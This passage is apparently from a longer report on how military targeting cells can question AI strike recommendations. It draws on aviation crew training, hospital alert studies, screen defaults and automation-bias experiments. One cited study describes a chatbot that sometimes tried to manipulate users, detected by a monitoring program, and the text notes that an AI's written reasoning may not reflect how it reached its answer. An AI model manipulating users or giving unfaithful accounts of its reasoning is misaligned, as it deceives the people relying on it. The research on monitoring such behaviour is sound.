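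The newest review, *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It cites two large reviews covering aviation and other fields. Both found that trainees liked the training and reported better attitudes and behaviour, but neither could establish whether their organisations became safer. *Whither CRM?* also cites a recent study in which many first officers still hesitated to speak up, more than 40 years after the NASA workshop.

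Fear of the consequences may explain some of that silence. In 1996 a Continental Airlines jet crashed in Houston after the captain rejected the first officer's request to abandon the landing and the first officer let the matter drop. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that American investigators then asked regulators to make airlines promise pilots "no negative repercussions for appropriate questioning".

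Military aircrews take this training too. The American services still teach seven skills they chose in the 1990s, including assertiveness. Pollitt and colleagues cite a 2019 assessment that found inexperienced trainers and a model that had barely changed in decades. An army that trained its targeting staff this way could expect some change in how people talk to each other, at least for a few years, but it would have much less reason to expect a measurable fall in mistaken strikes.

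### Contradicting a senior and a system

An analyst who doubts an AI-recommended target that a colonel has endorsed contradicts both the colonel and a system that the armed forces have tested, bought and told everyone to use, whereas a flight engineer who doubts the captain contradicts only one person. The analyst could ask a colleague how they chose a target, but software may give only a score, and objecting to that score can sound like claiming to know better than the institution.

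People who defer to superiors may also be more inclined to defer to machines. Helmreich and colleagues report that pilots from countries with a strong respect for authority or preference for fixed rules tended to question cockpit automation less, while pilots from other countries were more willing to switch it off. Differences between countries in airline rules or training could explain part of this. If the same pattern holds within a headquarters, the staff least likely to challenge a colonel would also be the least likely to question the software the colonel uses.

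Sometimes, though, a junior analyst can raise a doubt by citing information on the screen. The analyst can point out that the confidence score has dropped, or that a key source is three weeks old, without having to tell the colonel he is wrong.

How hard it is to object depends heavily on a person's job. The table describes a typical Western headquarters, though arrangements differ between forces. The battle captain is the officer who runs the operations centre during a shift.

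| Role | Usually knows | Can stop | Risks by objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The sources behind the target and which of them are weak | A target nobody senior has taken up yet | A reputation for being slow or difficult |
| Legal adviser | The law, the damage estimate and whatever evidence the staff provide | Usually nothing alone, but few commanders want to strike against recorded legal advice | Being left out of later decisions |
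| Battle captain | Where friendly troops are, which aircraft are available and what the drone feed shows | A request, for the few minutes it takes to check something | Blame for the delay if the target escapes |
| Commander | The mission and a summary of the target | The strike | Having to answer for a lost target |

The analyst knows the evidence best but has the least power to stop the strike. The commander can override the system without contradicting anyone senior in the room, but the summary the commander receives may give no reason to do so. Doubts also tend to get lost as a target moves up the chain of command. An analyst might write that a building is probably a command post but that one source is old. The battle captain hears only that it is probably a command post, and the commander sees it listed as a command post with a score of 0.94.

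The legal adviser can object more easily than the analyst because objecting is part of the job, and a military lawyer can usually phone a more senior lawyer elsewhere. Analysts seldom have such backing or explicit authority to decide, and having that authority can reduce the blame a person faces.

The battle captain may be the most useful person to train. He or she often sees new information first, such as people carrying stretchers out of the building, and can ask for a few minutes without rejecting the recommendation. When the officer on the USS Vincennes said the aircraft might be commercial, his captain only raised a hand in response. Graded assertion would have given him a next step, such as asking the captain to hold fire until someone had checked the aircraft's altitude.

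### The automated checklist experiments

Hay, the Army psychologist, wrote for the Modern War Institute that automation can also make teams less likely to question each other. By his account, crews with automated checklists in NASA flight-deck experiments followed wrong cues more often and talked less before deciding. He expects soldiers to do the same.

Data on how crew habits affect who speaks up are limited. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) analysed video of 12 two-pilot airline crews in a NASA simulator. Four crews used a paper checklist, four used an electronic one that required them to touch each item on a screen, and four used an automatic version that checked about 70% of the items itself. Just after takeoff, a bird strike damaged both engines, the right one much more severely, and a fire warning flashed for nine seconds.

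One of the four crews using paper checklists wrongly shut down the left engine, as did five of the eight using electronic checklists. With so few crews, the difference could easily be luck. If the type of checklist had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 27% of the time. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, took the results as a warning that more automatic checklists may discourage crews from gathering information.

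Segal found no significant difference in how much the three groups of crews talked overall, so the count does not support the claim that automation made crews talk less. The automatic-checklist crews did a larger share of their talking during the emergency, and an expert who sat in the cockpit rated them highest for communication and decision-making. But the crews that kept both engines running had discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. The content of a crew's discussion before a decision may therefore matter more than the amount.

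Pilots also learn from watching each other. In nine of the 12 crews, when one pilot touched the checklist screen, the other looked across at it more often than chance would predict. Segal imagines an aircraft that pilots control by thought alone, in which a copilot could not catch a mistake in time because no hand would move towards the wrong lever. Similarly, when an analyst in a targeting cell accepts a target with one click, the people at the next desk may not know there was anything to question.

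### Adding a second person

One possible remedy is to have two people check the machine. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested this with 144 students who did a simulated flying task alone or in pairs. An automated aid prompted them to respond to gauges and map positions. Six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map showed was wrong. The researchers had told the students that these instruments were always accurate.

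On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a second person made no significant difference. Displaying the word "Verify" next to every instruction did not help, and neither did telling participants beforehand that they must verify. Teaching them that people tend to over-rely on such aids did help:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
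| Told they could check the instruments | 3.84 |
| Told they must check the instruments | 3.31 |
| Also taught about over-reliance on automation | 2.59 |

Even the best-trained group followed more than two in five wrong instructions. The second student was also doing multiplication problems and looking at the same screen as the first. A second reviewer with no other task and a separate source of information might do much better. Still, the result is evidence against simply adding a signature or a warning that appears every time. It fits Pollitt and colleagues' recommendation that airlines explicitly train crews to challenge and verify what AI tells them.

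### Five procedures for approving a strike

The article on The Cove proposes five procedures that Australian units could adapt. It describes a ninety-second scene in which a commander with no set procedure improvises one over two radios, asking the legal officer whether they are working to their ally's standard or their own. The commander authorises the strike, which goes as planned, and thinks about it for the next six months.

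The article presents the procedures as drafts to provoke discussion and gives no timings, so the delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Procedure | Crew lesson it applies | Delay before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken call and response | Reading instructions back aloud | 10 to 20 seconds |
| Bias flag | Raising a concern without demanding a halt | A few seconds |
| Second authority | Having another pilot cross-check | Under a minute if the person is already listening, otherwise several minutes |
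| Legal officer's script | Asking for doubts as a matter of routine | 30 seconds to two minutes |
| Review trigger | Reporting and discussing incidents afterwards | None |

In the call and response, the operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and any warning about its data. The commander acknowledges each item aloud. Others in the room can hear the exchange, so a battle captain who hears that the data came from an ally can ask about it. But people can recite correct information and still miss the problem. Meurs was accurately reading back the KLM jet's route as the jet started down the runway without takeoff clearance.

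The bias flag marks targets for which the training data are of unknown origin, came from a partner or were used to train a recently updated model. It changes the paperwork and can prompt a later review, but it does not stop the strike. An analyst can raise it without accusing anyone of a mistake. On a coalition operation, however, nearly every target might carry the flag, and people would soon ignore it, as Skitka's students seem to have ignored "Verify". The flag would be more useful if units used it sparingly.

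The second authority must approve strikes that exceed a set level of risk or are based on a partner's recommendation. Only this one of the five procedures clearly gives someone besides the commander the power to hold up a strike. Skitka's result suggests that the second authority should examine the sources before seeing the score. The second authority should also not work for the commander, or the second check will have the same authority gradient as the first.

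The legal officer's script has five questions. The first four cover whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, whether the expected harm is proportionate, where the data came from and whether Australian rules permit the strike. The fifth is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. It prompts for doubts, so nobody has to volunteer them. But the legal officer in the scene has only thirty seconds, or six seconds per question. If the commander names something worth asking, the procedure should provide time to ask it.

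The review trigger requires a record of the model, its confidence score and the checks people made. A higher formation can compare these records across units. Airlines have had some success with similar reporting. Helmreich and colleagues describe a confidential programme at American Airlines that drew nearly 6,000 reports in two years. Like the mishap reports that CSET recommends, the Australian records would have to include refusals and come with protection from punishment.

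By the fastest estimates, the call and response plus the script would take about 40 of the 90 seconds. A second authority could use the rest only if it had been listening from the start. None of the five procedures covers what a junior should do if the commander hears the objection and carries on. A two-challenge rule could fill that gap by letting an analyst take a specific concern to the second authority after raising it twice.

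### How far the cockpit comparison goes

Everyone in a cockpit wants to land safely, and a captain who ignores a good warning may die with the crew. A targeting cell exists to harm an enemy. The people killed by a strike on the wrong building are usually far from the commander, while waiting too long may get the commander's own troops killed. An officer who objects therefore has more reason than a first officer to fear that colleagues will see the objection as a lack of commitment to the mission.

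Flight crews who disagree also usually have a safe option, such as staying on the ground or abandoning a landing and trying again. At Tenerife, waiting would have meant a delay and perhaps a cancelled flight. The consequences of holding fire are harder to predict because the target may escape or attack first.

Pilots at large American airlines mostly advance by seniority, so a captain has little influence over a first officer's promotion, whereas an analyst's superior may write the report that decides the analyst's promotion. If first officers still hesitate to speak up, analysts probably hesitate more.

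In artillery units, anyone who sees an unsafe condition can call a halt to firing, whatever their rank. Gunners accept this because the halt is brief and the reason is usually obvious. A targeting cell could adopt a similar rule for strikes that are not urgent. Anyone present could hold a strike once, for ten minutes, by naming a specific fact that needs checking. The commander could end the hold early, but would have to give the reason aloud in front of the person who called it.

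## How screens, defaults and paperwork make refusal easy or hard

A rule that lets anyone in a targeting cell hold a strike for ten minutes is of little use if the software offers only "approve" and "reject". The screen's design determines how much work each choice takes and what happens if the officer makes no choice. Armed forces publish little about their screens, so much of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where software interrupts doctors with advice many times a day.

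### When the officer does nothing

Software can give a human control over a strike in three main ways. Approval by consent means the system acts only if an officer approves. Approval by exception means it acts unless an officer objects before a timer runs out. The third way is to offer the officer a set of options, such as a strike tonight, a strike tomorrow with a smaller bomb, or no strike, with none preselected.

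The table shows the number of steps on simple, imagined versions of these screens. Each click or entry is one step. When an officer rejects a strike, the consent and exception screens prompt for a reason.

| Arrangement | If the officer does nothing | Accept | Reject | Postpone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | No strike | 2 (approve, confirm) | 3 (reject, give a reason, confirm) | 0, or 1 with a hold button |
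| Exception | The strike goes ahead | 0 | 3, before the timer runs out | 1 with a hold button, otherwise 3, because the officer has to reject |
| Options, none preselected | No strike | 2 (choose a strike, confirm) | 2 (choose "no strike", confirm) | 0, or 1 with a hold button |

When a system needs an officer's consent to strike, a distracted officer cannot launch a strike by accident. But an unanswered recommendation stays in the queue, and colleagues can't tell whether the officer is checking it or has missed it. A hold button that displays the officer's name and the time would show them that the officer is checking it.

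When a system acts unless an officer objects, a strike goes ahead even if the officer has left to answer the phone. The log then looks the same as if the officer had studied the target and agreed. The case for this arrangement is clearest in missile defence, where doing nothing could mean losing a ship. Patriot air defence batteries have an automatic mode that fires unless the crew intervenes. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts some supervised systems from its special senior review if they defend bases or ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. Delaying a strike on a building rarely carries the same risk.

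A timer can also make a veto useless. If rejecting a strike takes three minutes of form-filling and the timer allows two, the officer cannot refuse in time. To prevent this, the software would have to let the officer stop the strike first and explain afterwards.

An officer can choose "no strike" as easily as a strike if the system lists both as options. If it lists only strikes, the officer has to find another way to refuse.

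The effects of these defaults reverse when the system warns against a strike. Suppose it detects a family in a building that the commander has already approved as a target. An inattentive officer will let the strike go ahead if the warning takes effect only once accepted, but not if it blocks the strike until overruled. A force could therefore require an officer's consent for strikes but let warnings take effect unless an officer overrules them, so that doing nothing always meant holding fire. The force would lose some targets to false warnings.

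### The time cost of 100 recommendations

Suppose accepting a recommendation takes 5 seconds and rejecting one takes 3 minutes of form-filling. An officer who rejects *r* recommendations out of 100 needs:

*5 × (100 − r) + 180 × r = 500 + 175r seconds*

| Recommendations rejected | Total time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| 5 | 22 minutes 55 seconds |
| 10 | 37 minutes 30 seconds |
| 20 | 66 minutes 40 seconds |

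One rejection takes as long as 36 acceptances. An officer with an hour can reject at most 17 targets. If 20 are wrong, even an officer who knows which ones has to approve three of them or leave part of the list unfinished. These times cover only the clicks and the form, not reading the evidence.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people respond differently to an AI's output when rejecting it takes extra work. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. To reject a figure, some participants only had to mark it as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group rejected fewer figures and let more errors through.

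They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% for the others. That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took. The extra work discouraged both good and bad rejections, which supports the concern that easier refusal would mean more rejections of good advice. But groups with similar accuracy can still cause different amounts of harm, and typing in a number is a much smaller burden than filling in a three-minute form.

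### A button for "not yet"

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors used an alert in an American primary care trial. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the record of a patient with kidney disease and high blood pressure, and it recommended a drug, with the order already ticked. To continue, the doctor had to accept the alert, override it with a reason, or postpone it by choosing "remind me next visit", which needed no reason.

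The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and deferred it 14.6% of the time. Most of the overrides were effectively delays. In 650 of the 742, the doctor's stated reason was a plan to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the record or talk to the patient. Including the deferrals, doctors put off the decision in about two-thirds of cases.

Some doctors may have picked those reasons just to close the window. Samal and colleagues think the reasons were mostly sound, though they suspect some doctors deferred to avoid giving a reason. If officers have similar doubts but no hold button, they must either approve or reject targets they only wanted to check. If rejecting a target takes three minutes on their screen, approving it will often be easier.

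A postponed decision has to be faced again later. Doctors who deferred the blood pressure alert deferred it again at the next visit in about 10% of cases. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that postponing an alert about smoking saved doctors no time compared with completing it, partly because the alert reappeared. A hold in a targeting cell would be more useful if it recorded what the officer was waiting for and until when, such as "second drone pass, 14:20". Otherwise the officer may face the same question again with no new information.

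To accept the blood pressure alert, a doctor clicked to move the ticked orders into a basket and then had to sign them. Doctors signed only about a third of the orders for new drugs and blood tests, and an even smaller share of the orders to change an existing dose. The separate signing step evidently gave them a chance to change their minds. Even so, they appear to have signed four drug orders by mistake. One patient found a drug on their list that they had never taken, which the doctor put down to a misunderstanding. A preselected strike option carries the same risk of mistaken approval, and nobody can cancel a strike after it has been carried out.

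### Ranks, colours and confidence scores

A screen can also influence an officer before the officer clicks anything. A ranked list encourages officers to start with the top target, and an officer who skips it may feel the need to explain why. The ranking may also combine the value of destroying a target with the strength of the evidence about what it is, so a valuable target could come first even when that evidence is weak.

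Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in all. In one study, people using a dashboard to choose job candidates did less checking when it showed a single overall score than when it showed separate scores for education, skills and personality. Their decisions were no worse, so the single score may just have saved time. In targeting, though, separate scores for identity, military value and civilian harm would let an officer see which part of the case was weak.

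Colour can narrow attention in a similar way. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 92 radiologists in which heat maps marked suspicious areas on breast scans. The maps helped when the AI was right and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas. The differences between the groups were not significant overall, so the evidence is only suggestive. A red outline around a suspected command post might draw an officer's attention away from a nearby school.

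The meaning of a confidence score depends on where the system was tested, though the score looks more informative than a colour. Oktenli, in *Military AI*, an opinion article, points out that a score of 87% is informative in conditions like those of the tests and almost meaningless elsewhere, but looks the same on the screen in both cases. For example, a system tested on military trucks in open desert might give 87% for a lorry in a crowded city. Oktenli would display the score with a statement of whether the case falls within the tested range, and would automatically reduce the system's authority to act when it does not. That would help only if the developers knew the range well enough to recognise a case outside it.

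Adding an explanation to a recommendation does not always reduce overreliance. Romeo and Conti found that explanations often increased people's trust in a system without making their decisions more accurate, and that some people followed wrong advice more readily because it came with an explanation. They also report that in a study of 731 people solving mazes, explanations could reduce overreliance under certain conditions, especially when an easy explanation accompanied a hard task. On a targeting screen, a link to the original drone image may therefore help an officer more than a paragraph about how the model reached its answer.

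### Asking for a reason

People who favour written reasons argue that they deter careless overrides, which can do harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, found that patients were more likely to be harmed by a drug when a doctor had overridden an alert inappropriately than when the override was justified.

The best evidence that asking for reasons helps comes from two trials on antibiotics, which doctors often prescribe for coughs and colds that the drugs cannot cure. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes an alert that summarised the guidelines and asked the doctor to justify the prescription. Other clinicians could read the answer in the patient's record. If the doctor wrote nothing, the record would state that the doctor had given no justification.

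That first trial was a small pilot and found no significant effect. In a larger trial with the same methods, inappropriate prescribing fell 7 percentage points more in the intervention group than in the comparison group (uncertainty range 2.9 to 9.1 points), according to the review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*.

A written reason can also protect an officer who rejects a target that turns out to be real, because a note made at the time is evidence of care. The radiologist's extra reading was similar evidence, and it made mock jurors more lenient.

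But in the antibiotic trials, only doctors who went ahead with the prescription had to explain themselves. A targeting screen that demands a reason only for rejection puts that burden on the officer who holds back. The larger trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, explains that asking people to justify a choice signals that the authorities do not recommend it. An officer who sees a form only after clicking "reject" will probably conclude that headquarters wants approvals.

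The same signal would be useful for warnings to hold fire, so the screen should require the fuller explanation from an officer who strikes despite the warning.

Reminding people that they are responsible seems to do much less. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks support as a remedy for automation bias, citing the job-candidate study, in which stressing responsibility did not make people check more. In Skitka's study, students told to verify the instructions did little better than the others. The antibiotic alert went further than a reminder because it required doctors to write something their colleagues could read.

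### When reasons become boilerplate

A required reason is worth little if people stop thinking about what they write. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined two and a half years of drug alerts at two Saudi hospitals. The software produced 4.4 million alerts, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Each override required a choice from a menu:

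- In 43.4% of overrides the choice was "Physician Approved Override", which only states that the override happened.
- In 37.7% it was "No Overridden Reason Selected".
- Doctors typed their own text in fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

The doctors may have had good reason to override the alerts. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most types of alert, so 79% is not the rate for the hospitals as a whole. The pharmacists approved of 86% of the overrides of warnings that a prescription duplicated another drug, which made up about 80% of all alerts, but only 43% of the overrides of warnings about a newly recorded allergy.

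When most warnings do not matter, people stop reading them and miss the few that do, a problem hospital staff call alert fatigue. Inpatient doctors in the Saudi study received more than three alerts for every drug they ordered. These alerts warned against a prescription, so the closest military equivalent is an officer who dismisses a true warning about civilians after dismissing dozens of false ones.

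Stock answers are common elsewhere too. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of warnings about dangerous drug combinations, doctors most often chose "will monitor as recommended", and they gave a reason in their own words for only 3.6% of 496 overrides. Reviewers judged almost a third of the 496 inappropriate. The same phrase was the most common reason in Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. A doctor who chooses it may well intend to monitor the patient, but a reviewer can't tell from the record.

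An officer's stock phrase would give equally little protection, because an investigator who found "insufficient confidence" recorded for 60 rejections in a row would learn nothing about the one under investigation.

### Brief reasons for both choices

A force could ask for a short reason whether the officer accepts or rejects, so that rejecting takes no longer than accepting. If each reason takes 20 seconds and each click takes 5, a hundred decisions would take 41 minutes 40 seconds, however many the officer rejected. That is about four minutes longer than the earlier screen takes with ten rejections, but it is quicker than that screen once the officer rejects 12 or more.

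The main objection is that officers required to give a hundred reasons would resort to stock phrases. The software could instead prompt for a reason on a random one in five decisions, including both approvals and rejections, and always when civilians were nearby. Answering the random prompts alone would take 15 minutes in total. But an officer who wasn't prompted might leave no explanation for a decision that later went wrong, so the screen should also let officers add a note to any decision.

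The wording of the question also matters. An officer asked "Why did you approve this target?" may simply write "valid military target". Asking "Which source, apart from the system, supports the identification?" instead requires a fact that a reviewer can check, and an officer who cannot name such a source has a good reason to wait.

Software can record much of the rest. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want military systems to keep logs and readable traces of the AI's reasoning so that others can audit its output. If the system automatically stored its sources, score and recommendation, the officer would not have to copy them into a form and could spend the 20 seconds on information the system lacked. Someone would also need to check the traces, since an AI's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

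### Judging before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people think at the moment of decision. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them online with 199 Americans. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases.

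In the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the AI's suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. In the ordinary designs, they saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation. One ordinary version also displayed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low, but this addition made no significant difference.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs | No AI |
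|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Designs that forced people to think reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, accuracy on the rest would have fallen from about 72% to 67%. This rough estimate suggests that the designs also led people to reject some good advice.

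The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Participants found them more complex than the ordinary designs, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from them. Officers who are tired and behind schedule on a night shift might therefore benefit less than the average participant did.

Later results are mixed. Romeo and Conti describe studies of doctors who saw the AI's advice either before or after making their own diagnosis. Seeing the advice first improved their accuracy, but also made them more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. Doctors who diagnosed first sometimes clung to their own view, and sometimes became complacent when the AI agreed with them. In other experiments, people trusted their own judgment more when they had more time before seeing the advice, and relied more on the AI when they had to decide quickly afterwards.

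*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three forcing designs it tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations. In the paper's own experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them. A separate program monitored the conversation and, in some versions, warned them of manipulation as it happened.

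Without a warning, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A simple warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other rates. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment cannot show that writing a response made the warning less effective, but it provides no evidence that writing helped.

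Chatbot advice about a holiday is very different from targeting, but the result is a reason to try short, specific warnings before adding another form. A line reading "main source is 19 days old" takes a second to read and gives the officer something to act on. If such a warning appeared on every target, officers would soon ignore it, as happened with the Saudi drug alerts.

Forcing designs suit analysts better than commanders, as does the radiologist's double reading. Talbert proposes hiding the confidence score. The screen could also hide the system's label until the analyst has identified the object, perhaps only for targets near civilians. The meal experiment suggests that analysts would then reject some correct identifications as well as wrong ones.

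### What is known about military screens

Public descriptions of military systems give much more detail about what the software can do than about what an officer has to click. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed mainly American products for helping commanders and acknowledged that they lacked exact information about how each one works internally. Company demonstrations showed assistants that could identify enemy units, draft plans and send commands directly to a remotely piloted vehicle. Users typed requests in ordinary language, which Probasco and colleagues fear encourages them to treat the software as a human companion. Companies also use demonstrations to sell their products, so the version shown may differ from the one in a headquarters.

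*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American programmes that use or may use language models for military decisions. One is Thunderforge, a system meant to draft operation plans and orders, which Drinkall describes as having built-in human oversight. That description could fit a screen where a planner must approve every order, or one where orders go out unless the planner objects.

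Maven lets users validate the AI's labels, and the Israeli army says the Gospel shows analysts the information behind each recommendation. These descriptions don't show how many steps it takes to reject a target, whether the screen preselects an option, or whether it has a hold button. It is also unclear whether officers must explain rejections but not approvals, and what happens when nobody responds to a recommendation.

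A defence ministry could answer those questions without disclosing how accurate a system is or how it finds targets. A parliamentary committee or an auditor could also watch a trained officer accept, reject and postpone the same practice target, and time each action.

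## How a system's good record makes the next refusal harder

Even when a screen makes rejecting a target as quick as approving it, an officer still has to decide whether to act on a doubt. That decision depends partly on how often the system has been right before. Officers should trust a system more when it has a good record, but that record also gives them less reason to check the next recommendation and makes anyone who objects look more likely to be mistaken.

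### What a doubt is worth

Suppose an officer checks every recommended strike and doubts 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. If the system is right 95% of the time, 1,000 recommendations will include 50 wrong and 950 right. The officer will doubt 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones. So when the officer doubts a recommendation, the chance that it is wrong is 40 in 135, or about 30%.

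If the system improves until it is right 99% of the time, the same check leads the officer to doubt 8 wrong recommendations and 99 right ones. A doubted recommendation now has only a 7.5% chance of being wrong. The officer is as perceptive as before, but overriding the system at every doubt would be a mistake more than nine times in ten.

Those overrides can still be worth making if a wrong strike is bad enough. Let *k* be the harm of wrongly striking divided by the harm of wrongly holding back. Overriding on a doubt then does less harm than approving when:

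*k > right recommendations doubted ÷ wrong recommendations doubted*

| System is right | Wrong recommendations doubted, per 1,000 | Right recommendations doubted, per 1,000 | Chance of error after a doubt | Overriding does less harm if *k* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 2.4 |
| 99% | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | 12.4 |
| 99.9% | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% | 125 |

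An officer who thinks a wrong strike is four times as bad as a wrong refusal should refuse over a doubt if the system is right 95% of the time, but approve despite the doubt if it is right 99% of the time. An officer who thinks a wrong strike is 20 times as bad, perhaps because the building may be a clinic, should refuse in both cases.

A specific fact can outweigh a system's very good record, though general unease usually can't. Suppose a drone operator sees people carrying stretchers into the target building, which would happen at half of wrongly identified targets but only one in 1,000 real ones. Even if the system is right 99% of the time, the chance that it has misidentified this one is then about 83%.

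When the doubt is weaker, a delay may be better than a rejection. If a second, independent check of the same quality also raises a doubt, the chance of error at 99% accuracy rises from 7.5% to 39%. If it raises none, the chance falls below 2%. The second check could therefore change the right decision for any *k* between about 1.5 and 56, provided the target will still be there. But the checks must be independent, and a second analyst who reads the same intercepted messages may repeat the first one's mistake.

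A good record also makes dissent socially harder, as the same figures show. An officer who reviewed 20 recommendations a day from the 99% system and refused at every doubt would refuse about two a day and stop a bad strike about once every six days. Colleagues could fairly say that this officer was nearly always wrong, even if the refusals prevented more harm than they caused. An officer who expected equal blame for wrongly refusing and wrongly approving would refuse only if the recommendation had at least a 50% chance of being wrong, and a single ordinary doubt does not raise the chance that high at any level in the table.

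The 80% and 10% figures are invented, and real checks may be worse. The bail judges' poor overrides suggest that people can be confident in their doubts even when those doubts have little value.

### Why people stop checking

The calculation assumes that officers go on checking as carefully as before. With the 95% system, an officer who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 bad recommendations through in every 1,000. If the system improves to 99% and the officer stops checking altogether, 10 still get through. The officer would no longer reject good targets by mistake, but the number of wrong strikes would stay the same.

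Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people do relax in this way. Forty people used a flight simulator. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for faults. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were much worse than the others at catching faults the routine missed.

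*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report by largely the same team, gives more detail on an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Each 10-minute period contained 16 faults, of which the more reliable version of the routine caught 14 and the less reliable version caught nine. People whose routine alternated between the two versions were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose routine stayed constant caught far fewer, with no significant difference between the two versions. When the routine shut down for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used a constant routine improved but never caught up with the other group.

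In that experiment, people relaxed because the routine was consistent, whether or not it was good. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this because they thought people form an early opinion of a machine and stop revising it if nothing changes. An officer could become complacent about a mediocre targeting system in the same way if its performance stayed consistent.

This complicates the claim in Kahn and colleagues' West Point study that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. They rely on a review that found more errors among people using automation that was always highly accurate than among people using automation whose accuracy varied. That comparison changes both accuracy and consistency, so it can't show which one matters.

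The better routine in the 1992 experiment missed one fault in eight, which may be too many to show what happens when failures are rare. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) provides better evidence about accuracy. It reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching a display for failures. Reliability levels like those of real equipment severely impaired their monitoring. Participants trusted more reliable systems more, and those who reported more trust monitored less well. Their monitoring of highly reliable systems also got worse with experience.

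In all of these tasks, people also had something else to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was to watch for faults caught them efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also links complacency to tasks competing for attention. These findings might suggest that an analyst who only checks targets is safe from complacency.

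Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, give a reason to doubt that. In the research they reviewed, people also followed wrong advice when they had only one task, typically when they had to diagnose a problem and the advice was hard to verify. Deciding from intercepted messages whether a building is a command post is much more like diagnosing a problem than watching a gauge. But they warn that few studies tested the bias against a control condition, so its size is uncertain.

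A newer experiment, closer to military work, gave mixed results. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people, mostly students, to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle each time. Its advice was right on 65% of missions for half the participants and 90% for the rest, and everyone learned after each mission whether the advice had been right.

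Some participants also saw how the adviser had calculated its scores. In that group, people with the less reliable adviser rejected 76% of its wrong plans, while people with the more reliable (90%) adviser rejected 65%. Reliability made no clear difference among participants with a simpler display, and its overall effect was not significant. The fuller display stopped people from mishandling the less reliable adviser's good advice, but it did not help them catch the more reliable adviser's mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with the more reliable adviser did not study the extra information closely, but the study did not track where participants looked.

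People may defer even when a system is usually wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which some participants could consult AI advice that was wrong more often than right. These participants almost stopped answering "I don't know", got more answers wrong and felt more confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants sought the advice less and admitted ignorance somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without AI. "I don't know" is often an officer's best reason for a delay, so this result is worrying even for a system with no record.

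A force still has reason to prefer a reliable system. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a highly reliable aid made people more accurate on difficult problems than they were on their own, while a less reliable one made no clear difference.

### Three months with a robot adviser

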